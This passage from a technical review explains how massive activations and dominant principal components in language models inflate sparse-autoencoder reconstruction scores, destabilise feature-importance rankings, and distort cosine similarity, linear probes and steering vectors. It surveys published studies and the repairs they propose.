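Suppose all the other channels together have a variance of 2,000. The first principal component (PC1), the direction with the most variance, then runs along the extreme channel and accounts for $w_1 = 69{,}800 / 71{,}800 \approx 0.97$ of the variance. An SAE that reconstructed this channel and replaced every other channel with its average would explain 97% of the variance but contain nothing about the meaning of the text.

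Real models have several massive channels, but these grow together in fixed ratios, so they still form a single direction. Longer texts reduce $w_1$. If the invented value occurred on one token in 2,048, its variance would be about 4,400 and $w_1$ would fall to 0.69. Delisle and Tan saw the same decline in Pythia-160M, a small research model, where PC1 explained 88% of the variance in 128-token texts but 33% in 2,049-token texts.

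### The hidden reconstruction error

Delisle and Tan measured the consequences in ten language models: GPT-2, four Pythia models, Qwen-2.5-7B, two Llama-3.1 models and two Gemma 2 models. For each model, they recorded five million activations on Wikipedia text at the output of the middle layer. They subtracted the mean and trained TopK SAEs with four times as many features as channels and 64 active features per token. For most models they trained five such SAEs that differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data.

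A short derivation shows how PC1 distorts the score. Let $\mathbf{v}_1$ be the unit vector along PC1 and $\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$ the error on one token. The error has a part along $\mathbf{v}_1$ and a part $\mathbf{e}_\perp$ perpendicular to it, and their squared lengths add:

$$\lVert\mathbf{e}\rVert^2 = (\mathbf{v}_1^\top\mathbf{e})^2 + \lVert\mathbf{e}_\perp\rVert^2$$

Now average over all tokens and divide by the total variance $V$. Since PC1 has variance $w_1V$ and the other directions have $(1-w_1)V$, each part of the error can be written as its own FVU multiplied by its share of the variance:

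$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1-w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}}$$

Content FVU is the score for everything outside PC1. In the trained SAEs, less than 0.3% of the total error lay along PC1, so the first term almost vanishes:

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}} \approx \frac{\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}}}{1-w_1}$$

In Qwen-2.5-7B, $w_1$ is 0.99888 and the total FVU is 0.00037, so the SAE explains 99.96% of the variance. But dividing the total FVU by $1 - w_1$, which is 0.00112, gives a content FVU of 0.33. The total FVU therefore understates the content error by a factor of about 890. Seven of the models compare as follows.

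| Model | PC1's share of variance | Total FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 2.04% | 11.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 1.03% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 1.28% | 28.4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.86% | 22.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% |

The Qwen SAE's total FVU is 55 times lower than that of the Pythia-70M SAE, but its content FVU is about three times higher. The same problem affects comparisons between layers of one model, since PC1 accounts for 93% of the variance in the middle of Pythia-1.4B and 11% at the end. Comparisons between two SAEs for the same layer and the same texts are safer, because the factor $1/(1-w_1)$ is the same for both.

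The SAE's content FVU of 33% is still better than that of principal component analysis, which left 47% of the content variance in Qwen unexplained when Delisle and Tan picked the best 64 components for every token. But the SAE's reconstruction of the content is far from the near-perfect copy that its total score implies.

### Why the most important features change from run to run

Researchers studying how a model does something cannot inspect thousands of features, so they often rank them by importance. Delisle and Tan measured each feature's importance by setting it alone to zero in the SAE's reconstruction, passing the result to the rest of the model, and recording how much the model's prediction loss rose. They then checked whether the most important features recurred in SAEs trained with other seeds, counting a feature as recurring if some feature in the other SAE had a similar direction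 (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7).

Contrary to what one would expect, the features that GPT-2 depends on most recur less reliably than features picked at random. On average, 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 random features. Qwen-2.5-7B and the three larger Pythia models gave similar results. When importance was measured by mean ablation, which replaces a feature with its average, or by two gradient-based methods, still only 4% to 12.5% of GPT-2's top 50 recurred.

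The failures come from a small group of features that point partly along PC1, which Delisle and Tan call tiles. Each of the ten models has 38 to 106 tiles, about 1% of the dictionary. At most 2.6% of them recur, but their share of the total importance is 2 to 66 times their share of the dictionary. Features almost perpendicular to PC1 recur at the ordinary rate. Only half of the models have features that point almost exactly along PC1, and those few recur in every run.

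Tiles arise because an SAE can rebuild PC1 in infinitely many ways. To rebuild the vector $a\mathbf{v}$, where $\mathbf{v}$ is the direction of PC1, the SAE can use one feature along $\mathbf{v}$ with strength $a$. Two features that tilt away from $\mathbf{v}$ in opposite directions work equally well:

$$\mathbf{d}_\pm = \cos\theta\,\mathbf{v} \pm \sin\theta\,\mathbf{u}, \qquad \frac{a}{2\cos\theta}\,\mathbf{d}_+ + \frac{a}{2\cos\theta}\,\mathbf{d}_- = a\mathbf{v}$$

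Here $\mathbf{u}$ is any direction perpendicular to $\mathbf{v}$, and its two contributions cancel. The squared error is zero for every choice of $\mathbf{u}$ and every angle $\theta$ below 90 degrees, and two active features are well within the limit of 64. The TopK objective is the same for all of these solutions, so the one that training finds depends on the random seed.

In the invented example, $a$ is about 3,000. If $\theta$ is 60 degrees, both features have a strength of 3,000, and each adds 1,500 along $\mathbf{v}$ and about 2,600 along $\mathbf{u}$ or $-\mathbf{u}$. If another run ends up with a direction perpendicular to both $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$, its features have a cosine of $\cos^2\theta = 0.25$ with these two and do not count as matches.

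Removing one of the two features also leaves the other's 2,600 along $\mathbf{u}$ uncancelled. Ordinary content in the example has a typical length of about 45, the square root of 2,000, so the error is nearly 60 times larger. The loss jumps and the feature ranks as highly important, although the pair together represented only PC1. Delisle and Tan checked this by deleting only the part of each top feature that lies outside PC1. In four of the most affected models, this reproduced 88% to 100% of the loss increase from deleting the whole feature.

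The size of the effect depends on how researchers measure importance. When they replaced each of a feature's nonzero activations with another of its nonzero activations instead of zero, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 features recurred without any repair to the SAE. In Pythia-1.4B, the same change raised recurrence only to 27.5%. Ignoring the first token when measuring the loss raised GPT-2's recurrence from 5.5% to 70%. The problem affects only the top of the ranking and disappears once the list includes roughly 150 features.

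### What an L1 penalty changes

An L1 penalty breaks the tie in favor of the single aligned feature, which needs a total strength of $a$, while the tilted pair needs $a/\cos\theta$ (3,000 versus 6,000 in the example). When Delisle and Tan added a penalty of 0.3 times the sum of the strengths to the TopK objective in GPT-2, recurrence among the top 50 rose from 6.4% to 94.9%. The number of active features and the content FVU changed by less than 1%.

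Even with the penalty, features that pointed partly along PC1 still made up 73% of the top 50, down from 94%, and the number of such features per SAE rose from 65 to 1,307. The runs now mostly agreed on these features. The total FVU of 0.5% still hid a content FVU of 13.9%. The penalty can also be hard to tune. In a second set of GPT-2 runs, which also limited the size of each training update, the same penalty left an average of only 0.05 active features per token.

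Older SAEs, which use an L1 penalty instead of a fixed limit on the number of active features, had top-50 recurrence between 95% and 100% in all eight models that Delisle and Tan tested. JumpReLU and BatchTopK, which applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, showed the same instability as TopK wherever PC1 held at least 93% of the variance. The unstable rankings are therefore partly a side effect of newer designs, which no longer penalize the strength of feature activations. The misleading FVU comes from the model activations themselves, so changing the SAE design does not remove it.

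### Repairs that leave out tokens or rescale them

The simplest fix is to discard the first token of every text. In Llama-3.1-8B this cuts PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 3%, and it has a similar effect in GPT-2. PC1 still accounts for 92% of the variance in Pythia-1.4B and 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B, because later tokens also have extreme values. Even in Llama, the fix works only if the text begins with the BOS token. Without it, PC1 still accounts for 91% of the variance after the first token is discarded.

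Filtering by norm is more general because it discards every token with an unusually long vector, wherever the token occurs. Delisle and Tan removed vectors longer than ten times the median from the training data. On the remaining tokens, the GPT-2 SAE was about 1.5% better than the standard one, but the Qwen SAE was worse, with a content FVU of 34% compared with 28% for the standard SAE. On all tokens, including the extreme ones, content FVU in GPT-2 rose to 77, where an FVU of 1 is no better than predicting the average. Anyone who inserts such an SAE into a running model has to let the extreme tokens bypass it.

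Per-token normalization keeps every token but scales each vector to the same length before it enters the SAE. A token with a massive activation then counts no more than any other, so the score reflects ordinary tokens. But when the reconstruction is scaled back to the model's own units, a small relative error on a very long vector becomes a large absolute error. In GPT-2, per-token normalization left the content FVU almost unchanged at 13.8%. In Qwen, a version that also subtracts each token's average over its channels raised the content FVU to 47%, compared with 32% for the standard SAE.

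Whitening, which rescales the principal components so that no direction dominates, did better. In Qwen, it lowered the content error by 39% but raised the total error to 2.4 times the standard value, because it reconstructs PC1 less precisely.

### Repairs that remove one direction

A researcher who already has an SAE can leave it alone and exclude all features that point noticeably along PC1 from the ranking. Delisle and Tan set the limit at a squared cosine of 0.01, which excludes between 0.7% and 3.9% of the features. Their other repair, which they call bypass, takes PC1 out before training:

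1. Compute the mean and the direction $\mathbf{v}_1$ from saved activations.
2. Subtract the mean and the part along $\mathbf{v}_1$ from every vector, and train the SAE on what is left.
3. When the SAE's output goes back into the model, add the mean and the original PC1 part to it.

The percentages below show how many features recur in another run.

| Model | Whole dictionary, standard SAE | Top 50, standard SAE | Top 50, PC1-aligned features excluded | Top 50, trained without PC1 |
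|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46.6% | 5.5% | 77.5% | 73.0% |
| Pythia-70M | 47.0% | 47.5% | 81.5% | 81.0% |
| Pythia-160M | 49.0% | 13.0% | 87.0% | 83.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 62.9% | 6.0% | 90.0% | 92.0% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 62.4% | 4.0% | 96.0% | 95.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.2% | 39.5% | 90.5% | 94.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 47.8% | 6.0% | 95.0% | 99.5% |

Excluding the tiles works about as well as retraining for ranking features, and it takes almost no compute. In GPT-2, excluding them reduced the average effect of deleting a top-50 feature from 0.097 to 0.013 nats (the unit of prediction loss), so most of the apparent importance came from the tiles. Exclusion cannot improve the reconstruction, because it leaves the SAE unchanged.

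Bypass lowered content FVU by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 1% to 5% in the other models, probably because the standard SAE had been using about 63 of its 64 active features for PC1 on tokens with massive activations. In Qwen, it used 27 of the 64 for PC1 even on ordinary tokens. Replacing the model's activations with the SAE's output increases prediction loss, and with bypass this increase was 44% smaller than with a standard SAE in Qwen and 1% to 11% smaller in the others. Bypass stores one extra number per token, the coefficient of PC1. When Delisle and Tan cut the number of active features to 63 to compensate, Qwen kept 99% of its gain, and the three other models they tested kept 68% to 80%.

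Bypass also helped crosscoders, SAEs that read two sets of activations at once, such as those from two layers or two stages of training. In four such comparisons on Pythia-1.4B, the share of the top 50 that recurred rose from 3–4% to 83–93%.

None of this requires explaining massive activations. A researcher needs only the mean and one direction, which Delisle and Tan estimated from 50,000 saved activations. The model still receives its PC1, which is essential to some models. Replacing the PC1 coefficient with its average raised the loss of Qwen-2.5-7B from 2.6 to 8.4.

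### What the repairs do not improve

In sparse probing, a classifier has to recognise a property of a text, such as its sentiment or topic, from 20 SAE features. Averaged over four tasks, accuracy with bypass was within one percentage point of accuracy with a standard SAE in every model. The test selects features that carry information about the label, so it probably did not select the tiles even in the standard SAE. A classifier given only the PC1 coefficient reached 38% to 40% accuracy, little better than guessing on these tasks.

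Removing PC1 did not make the dictionaries as a whole more reproducible either, since between 44% and 68% of all features recurred in another run with or without it. Massive activations explain why the top of the ranking was unstable, but not why roughly a third or more of an SAE's features depend on the random seed.

Other tests gave mixed results. Delisle and Tan had one language model describe each feature and another predict from the description where the feature would be active. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing, the score for Qwen's 100 most important features rose from 0.52 to 0.72 with bypass, but Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 0.84 to 0.74. Many of Llama's tiles are active almost only on the first token, which may be an easy pattern to describe. They also edited five of the top features to switch a model's preferred verb between "is" and "are". Editing features chosen by the standard ranking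 never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. With bypass, the success rates were 7%, 38% and 2% respectively, so features that rank consistently are not necessarily useful for controlling a model.

These results also come from small SAEs. The largest has 32,768 features, and each was trained on five million tokens, compared with 4 to 16 billion for the SAEs in Gemma Scope. Doubling the number of SAE features for GPT-2 did not reduce the number of tiles. But most researchers rely on SAEs trained and released by large laboratories, so it matters more whether those have the same fault.

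### Outliers in released SAE collections

Laboratories had been handling outliers in SAE training for some time before Delisle and Tan measured the confound, with different methods and different results. The last column of the table gives the median ratio of content FVU to total FVU that Delisle and Tan found when they ran the released SAEs on Wikipedia text. A ratio of 1 means the usual score is accurate.

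| Collection | Models | Treatment of outliers | Content FVU divided by total FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 | Leaves out BOS, end-of-text and padding tokens | 1.05 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 | Same method as Gemma Scope, as far as its paper describes | 2.1 |
| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | Leaves out start, end and padding tokens | 1.02 |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs | GPT-2 | Centers and normalizes every token | 1.03 after normalization, 10.9 in the model's own units |
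| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | Filters out vectors with an extremely large norm | 98.8 on all tokens, about 1.03 after filtering |

Lieberum and colleagues also divide all activations by one fixed number. This lets training settings transfer between layers, but it does not change the size of an outlier relative to other values. Most of the reduction in the outliers' effect comes from leaving out the special tokens. This is less effective in the middle of the network, where the ratio reaches 1.25 in one layer of Gemma-2-2B and 1.56 in one layer of Gemma-2-9B.

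The same approach is no longer enough for Gemma 3. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) say in *Gemma Scope 2* that they largely kept the training method of the first collection, and they mention no new treatment of outliers. In one layer of Gemma-3-1B, an SAE with a total FVU of 12% has a content FVU of 27%. A ratio of 2.1 implies that about half of the variance lies along PC1 even though the special tokens are absent. A residual sink whose size varies from token to token would have this effect. Google DeepMind (2025) presents the new collection as a tool for studying jailbreaks and differences between a model's stated reasoning and its internal state, so errors that don't show up in the standard score could matter to safety researchers.

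Alibaba's Qwen team describes its filter for outliers in *Qwen-Scope* (2026). The outliers occur most often in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, especially on the first token. The paper gives no cutoff, so Delisle and Tan tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm. In the early and middle layers of Qwen3-8B, all three removed the same 0.8% of tokens and made the two scores nearly equal. In a late layer, the cutoff of 20 times the median removed nothing, and the first principal component still explained 75% of the variance.

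A user who does not know about the filter can get a false result from these SAEs. In layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, one of them has a total FVU of 0.23 on unfiltered text, which looks ordinary, but a content FVU of 20.8. The SAE was not trained on the extreme tokens, and its output on them is far from the original. This fault differs from the one in Qwen-2.5-7B, where the SAE reconstructed PC1 almost perfectly and the rest poorly.

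### Are dense features artifacts?

Some researchers suspected a simpler problem with SAEs. A feature should be active on few tokens, but every SAE has some dense features, which are active on more than 10% of tokens. These features are hard to interpret and look like a by-product of training. McDougall and colleagues added a penalty to Gemma Scope 2 that targets high-frequency features.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, argue that many dense features are real. They took an SAE for the last layer of Gemma-2-2B and zeroed the activations along the directions that its dense features span. A new SAE trained on the modified activations had almost no dense features. When they instead zeroed the directions spanned by an equal number of non-dense features, the new SAE still learned dense features. Dense features therefore come from the activations,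 not the training procedure.

They also found that dense features tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. This happens because feature strengths in an SAE cannot be negative, so a quantity that varies in both directions along a line needs one feature for each direction.

Several of these pairs track how far a token is from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence. Others favour all next tokens that begin with a certain letter. One group lies in directions that the final layer barely uses to compute the next token, and Sun, Stolfo and colleagues show that one pair in this group controls how spread out the model's predictions are. Removing one of the pair's two features lowered that spread. The effect mostly vanished when they held the RMSNorm scale factor constant, so the direction works by changing the length of the vector, much as Qiu and colleagues say outliers do.

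Evidence for other groups of features is weaker. Some seemed to stand for whatever the current text is about, and steering with them pushed the model's output towards that topic. But Sun, Stolfo and colleagues cannot rule out that these features have one general meaning that nobody has recognised.

The retraining test does not contradict the results on massive activations, because PC1 also comes from the activations, and models need it. A feature can be real in this sense and still mislead a researcher who thinks it represents a concept in the text. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues list features that reconstruct PC1 as one type of dense feature. The two studies also used largely different data, since the Gemma Scope SAEs that Sun, Stolfo and colleagues classified were not trained on activations from the BOS token.

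Frequency is a poor guide to which features come from massive activations. In Llama-3.1-8B the tiles are active almost only on the first token, so a penalty on frequent features would miss them. In Qwen-2.5-7B about 106 features align noticeably with PC1, and an ordinary token activates 27 of them, so each is active on about a quarter of tokens on average. A frequency penalty would act on these features, but also on those that track position or control the spread of the predictions. Excluding features by their alignment with PC1 works in both models and leaves most other dense features in the ranking.

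## How extreme channels distort probes, similarity scores and steering directions

An SAE has to reconstruct every channel, including any that holds most of the variance. Researchers also use activations in three simpler ways, without reconstructing them. They compare two activation vectors by cosine similarity, train a probe to predict a label from one vector, or add a steering vector to the residual stream to change the model's behaviour. Extreme channels can distort all three. Cosine similarity is easy to distort, whereas probes have lost little accuracy in the tests so far.

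### Cosine similarity

Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Take two unrelated vectors of length 10 with a cosine of 0, and add one channel in which both hold 100. The dot product rises from 0 to 10,000, and each squared length rises from 100 to 10,100:

$$\cos = \frac{100^2}{10^2 + 100^2} = \frac{10{,}000}{10{,}100} \approx 0.99$$

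Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that a few channels with high variance and means far from zero, which they called rogue dimensions, dominated cosine similarity scores in transformer language models. They tested several repairs. One standardizes each channel by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Another, which Mu and Viswanath proposed in 2018, subtracts the mean vector and removes the few directions with the most variance. A third replaces cosine similarity with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the channels' values, so making the largest value even larger doesn't change the score.

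Whether subtracting the mean is enough depends on the kind of outlier. If a residual sink holds 100 on every token, subtracting the mean sets it to zero and the cosine in the example returns to 0. If the 100 is a massive activation instead, centering hardly changes it, because the average of a rare value is small, and the cosine stays at 0.99. Standardizing works in both cases. If a channel holds $a$ on one token out of $n$ and 0 on the others, its standardized value on that token is

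$$\frac{a - a/n}{a\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)}} = \sqrt{n-1}$$

The size $a$ cancels, so with $n = 128$ the standardized value is 11.3 whether the original value was 100 or 3,000. In a vector of 4,096 channels whose other standardized values are around 1, that channel contributes about 3% of the squared length.

Later checks found that the damage varies. The 2024 paper *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* compares the ranking of similarity scores for English and Portuguese noun compounds before and after standardization. The rank correlation was between 0.86 and 0.98 in almost every case, but fell to 0.65 for LLaMA2 on one of the English sets. Rank correlation can miss this distortion, because an outlier can push every score close to 1 without changing their order. A ranking of pairs is therefore more trustworthy than a claim that two representations are 99%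 similar.

Researchers who study activation geometry now often correct for the problem from the start. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, predict how the average vector of each vocabulary item changes from layer to layer. They centre the vectors before computing similarity scores and report that leaving out the rogue dimensions improves their predictions further.

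Statistics that summarize a whole cloud of activations have the same weakness. The participation ratio estimates how many directions a model uses. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along principal component $i$, it is

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

and it equals 1 when all the variance lies along one direction. If PC1 holds a share $w_1$ of the variance, the ratio cannot exceed $1/w_1^2$. With $w_1 = 0.97$, the model appears to use about one direction, whatever the other 3% contains.

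Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, checked whether outliers affected the participation ratio, which they divide by the number of components to compare eight models. The largest channel held about 9% of the variance on average, and the five largest together about 19%. Limiting those five to within three standard deviations of their means left the ranking of the models unchanged. But these activations came from the last layer, and Llama-style models cancel their massive activations shortly before the output, so the check is reassuring only about that layer. In the middle layers, the participation ratio fell to the bottom of its range in all eight models, as it would if one direction dominated.

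### How an L2 penalty favours large channels

A linear probe computes a score $\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{h} + b$ from an activation vector $\mathbf{h}$, using weights $\mathbf{w}$ trained to fit the labels, and turns the score into a probability. Activation vectors have thousands of channels and labelled examples are often scarce, so researchers usually add an L2 penalty, $\lambda\sum_j w_j^2$, which limits how closely the probe can fit chance patterns by discouraging large weights.

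An L2 penalty on a probe's weights doesn't account for differences in scale between channels. Suppose two channels are equally informative, but one has a standard deviation of 1 and the other of 100. To move the score by 1 for each standard deviation, the first needs a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0.01, so their penalties are 1 and 0.0001. If the penalty is strong enough to matter, it makes the probe rely too much on the large channel, including any accidental correlation between that channel and the labels, and shrinks the weights on ordinary channels that may carry better evidence.

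Standardizing each channel removes this advantage. The probe reads

$$z_j = \frac{h_j - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

where $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the channel's mean and standard deviation in the training data. Every channel now has a standard deviation of 1, so equal effects cost the same. The finished probe is no more expensive to run, because the scaling folds into the weights: the score is still a single weighted sum of the raw activations, with weights $w_j/\sigma_j$.

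Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, give this reason for standardizing the inputs of a probe that detects unsupported claims. *HalluTracer* (2026) standardizes the outputs of attention heads before fitting L2-penalized classifiers for its truthfulness probe. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) uses the same step, but wrongly explains it by saying that high-variance channels dominate the penalty, when they almost escape it.

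According to *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026), most earlier work trained linear probes on raw activations without standardizing them. The paper also notes that, if the probe has a bias term, standardizing cannot change whether a straight boundary separates two classes. It changes only which of the possible boundaries the regularization penalty favours. In principle, then, standardizing does not improve a probe trained without a penalty, although it may make training run more smoothly.

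### Which tokens the probe reads

A probe for a whole text uses either the activations of one token or an average over many. If the average includes a sink, it includes the sink's massive activation divided by the number of tokens. The largest activation in LLaMA2-7B, 2,622, adds 131 to its channel's average in a 20-token text and 41 in a 64-token text, while a typical activation is around 0.2. The averaged channel therefore mostly measures length. If the harmful requests in a training set are shorter than the harmless ones, a probe can separate them without detecting harm. Standardizing does not prevent this, because the rescaled channel still varies with length.

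Rathmayr and colleagues avoid the first token by averaging activations over response tokens only. A language model reads some source passages, a question and a finished response, and the probe uses the average to predict whether the passages support the response. They left out the passages because responses to the same passages share those tokens whether or not they are faithful, rather than to avoid the first token. They measure performance by AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen unsupported response a higher score than a randomly chosen supported one, so 0.5 is guessing. Averaging beat reading a single token by at least 0.07 in all 28 combinations of layer and model that they tried.

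Response length alone still predicted the label somewhat, with an AUROC of 0.664. When Rathmayr and colleagues compared only responses of similar length, their best probe's AUROC fell from 0.894 to 0.881, so most of its performance came from something other than length.

Leaving out the first token probably did not remove every outlier, however. Three of the four models Rathmayr and colleagues used belong to the Qwen2.5 family, and in Qwen-2.5-7B later tokens also have extreme values. Standardization may therefore have mattered, but they did not train a version without it. With the default penalty and all channels, their probes fitted the training data almost perfectly but reached only 0.786 to 0.851 on new responses. A better-chosen penalty raised this to between 0.886 and 0.900, and keeping only the 512 main components of the standardized activations worked nearly as well. Since the penalty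 can evidently change a probe's performance this much, it is worth making sure that it affects all channels equally.

### How much accuracy probes lose

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested whether probes depend on the length of activation vectors. For seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, they trained separate probes on the raw vectors, the vectors rescaled to length 1, and the lengths alone. The labels came from four datasets on truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment.

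The raw and rescaled versions differed by at most 0.9 percentage points across the 28 combinations of model and dataset. Vector length alone gave accuracies between 45% and 58%, close to guessing. The table shows the toxicity results for four of the models, along with the variation in vector length (standard deviation divided by the mean) at three quarters of each model's depth.

| Model | Length variation, last prompt token | Length variation, all prompt tokens | Raw probe | Unit-length probe | Length-only probe |
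|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.0% | 140.0% | 84.0% | 83.9% | 53.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 8.8% | 149.6% | 83.9% | 84.5% | 47.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.2% | 478.8% | 80.6% | 80.2% | 52.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 52.7% | 99.6% | 65.9% | 65.0% | 46.6% |

The variation over all prompt tokens is so large because the first tokens act as attention sinks in the Llama and Qwen models and have unusually long activation vectors. A probe that reads only the last prompt token avoids most of this variation.

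But dividing a vector by its length leaves the ratios between its channels unchanged, so a channel that supplies 99% of the squared length before rescaling still supplies 99% afterwards. Aparin and Gaintseva's result means that these concepts do not depend on overall length, which does not rule out distortion by a single extreme channel.

Li and Subramani (2025) come closer to testing that in *Model Internal Sleuthing*. They trained probes on 25 models to recognise a word's inflection, such as plural or past tense, from its activation. In the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, one or two principal components held 50% to 90% of the variance, and these layers also had unusually large activations, up to about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Linear probes nevertheless identified the inflection of English words with 96% accuracy halfway through Qwen2.5-1.5B and 97% in Pythia-6.9B. Accuracy was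 also 97% in Llama-3-8B, where the same share of variance was spread over hundreds of components.

The largest values Li and Subramani saw in Llama-3-8B were only 30 to 40, although the model has massive activations on its first token. This is probably because they recorded only the words they were testing, which leaves out the BOS token. Excluding that token thus kept the extreme values out of the Llama probes, while the probes in Qwen and Pythia worked despite extreme values.

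The penalty on their probes was too weak to favour large channels much. The probes used ridge regression, which adds a constant, here 0.01, to the diagonal of $X^\top X$, where $X$ holds the training activations. With 1,000 training words, a channel with standard deviation 1 already has a diagonal entry of about 1,000, so adding 0.01 hardly affects the solution. The experiment shows that the information survives next to the outliers, but a strongly penalized probe on raw activations might still recover it less easily.

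Standardization aside, probes have the advantage of learning from labels, so a channel that is large for both classes does not help them much. PC1 alone predicted little in Delisle and Tan's classification tests, whereas an SAE has to account for it because of its size. For sentiment, toxicity, truthfulness and grammar, the evidence therefore suggests that a probe's accuracy is easier to protect than an SAE's features. None of these comparisons involved a probe for deception, where labelled examples are harder to obtain and accidental correlations matter more. The comparisons also measured accuracy, which can stay high even if the direction the probe learns is partly an artifact, and that direction matters when researchers use it to change a model.

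### When outliers enter a steering vector

The simplest steering vector is a difference of means. Researchers collect activations from texts that show a behaviour and from texts that do not, average each group, and subtract:

$$\mathbf{s} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_+ - \boldsymbol{\mu}_-$$

Researchers then add a multiple of the steering direction $\mathbf{s}$ to the residual stream while the model writes. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that this direction depends only on the two averages, whereas a trained probe depends on every example. A difference of means therefore has no penalty that could favour large channels, but it also cannot give noisy channels less weight.

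Subtracting one group's average activations from the other's removes an outlier if its average is the same in both groups. The BOS token's vector at a given layer is the same in every text, so it cancels. The cancellation fails if researchers average over whole texts and text length differs between the groups. A first-token activation of 2,622 adds 131 to its channel's average over 20 tokens but 105 over 25 tokens, so the steering vector contains a difference of 26 that reflects only length. Massive activations on full stops or line breaks also leave a remainder if they occur in more of one group's texts.

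Even when a channel has the same true mean in both groups, its sample means will differ by chance. With $N$ independent examples in each group, the difference has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/N}$, which is 8.8 for a channel with a standard deviation of 100 and 256 examples per group. If the behaviour shifts 100 ordinary channels by 0.5 each, those shifts form a vector of length 5. A typical error in the one large channel would be larger than this, so the steering vector would point mostly along that channel.

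Aparin and Gaintseva used 256 pairs of examples and read activations only at the last prompt token. Vector lengths vary little at that token in the Llama and Qwen models, so the steering vectors probably contain little of this error. Aparin and Gaintseva did not check individual channels.

Researchers can also take a steering direction from a standardized probe, but they need to convert it correctly to raw activations. The weights for scoring raw activations are $w_j/\sigma_j$, but a step along $\mathbf{w}$ in standardized coordinates changes the raw activations by $\sigma_j w_j$. The two differ by a factor of $\sigma_j^2$, which is 10,000 for a channel with a standard deviation of 100. An extreme channel therefore has almost no weight in the first version but can dominate the second. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* stores the scaling with each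 probe and applies it again when extracting the steering direction, but does not specify which conversion it uses.

### How vector length affects steering

An extreme activation also changes how strongly a given steering vector acts on a token. Let $r$ be the length of the token's vector, and let the vector start at right angles to the steering direction. To bring their cosine to a target $\gamma$, researchers have to add the unit-length direction with a strength of

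$$\alpha = \frac{r\,\gamma}{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}}$$

For $\gamma = 0.5$, an ordinary token's vector of length 50 needs a strength of 29, and a sink's vector of length 2,600 needs about 1,500. Adding the steering vector at strength 29 to every token raises the ordinary token's cosine to 0.5 but the sink's to only 0.01. The usual method of adding one fixed vector therefore barely turns the sinks.

Some newer methods set the cosine separately for each token and keep the vector's length constant. Aparin and Gaintseva compared six ways of steering to test whether the length should stay constant. In one experiment, they turned each token's vector to a chosen cosine and then multiplied its length by a factor between 0.9 and 1.2. The table gives the steered model's perplexity on ordinary text as a multiple of its perplexity without steering.

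| Target cosine | Length unchanged | Length multiplied by 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 |

Strong steering nearly destroyed the model's ability to predict text, and a longer vector limited the damage. Changing the length altered the intended effect, such as more positive or less toxic text, by at most 2.5 percentage points. Aparin and Gaintseva conclude that the angle controls the concept and the length controls fluency. They suggest that a longer vector leaves more room for other information. That explanation is doubtful for models with RMSNorm, since multiplying a whole vector by 1.2 does not change the normalized input to the next block. The scaling does make what later blocks add smaller relative to the vector, which may be why the output degrades less.

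Li and Subramani's steering results are harder to interpret. In their abstract, they report weaker steering in the layers where a few components dominate the variance. In their appendix, however, they report that steering changes the predicted inflection in 98% to 100% of cases at almost every depth in most models. The one exception is DeBERTa-v3-Large, which is not among the models with a sharp collapse in the middle layers. Li and Subramani also judged success by their own probe's predictions, not by the text the models wrote.

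The formula in that appendix can leave in an outlier that a difference of means would cancel. It subtracts $\lambda$ times the average of the other categories from the average of the target category, with $\lambda$ between 1 and 100. If a channel holds the same value $m$ in every category, the result contains $(1-\lambda)m$, which is zero for $\lambda = 1$ but $-4m$ for $\lambda = 5$. The main text describes scaling the whole difference, which would cancel $m$ for any $\lambda$.

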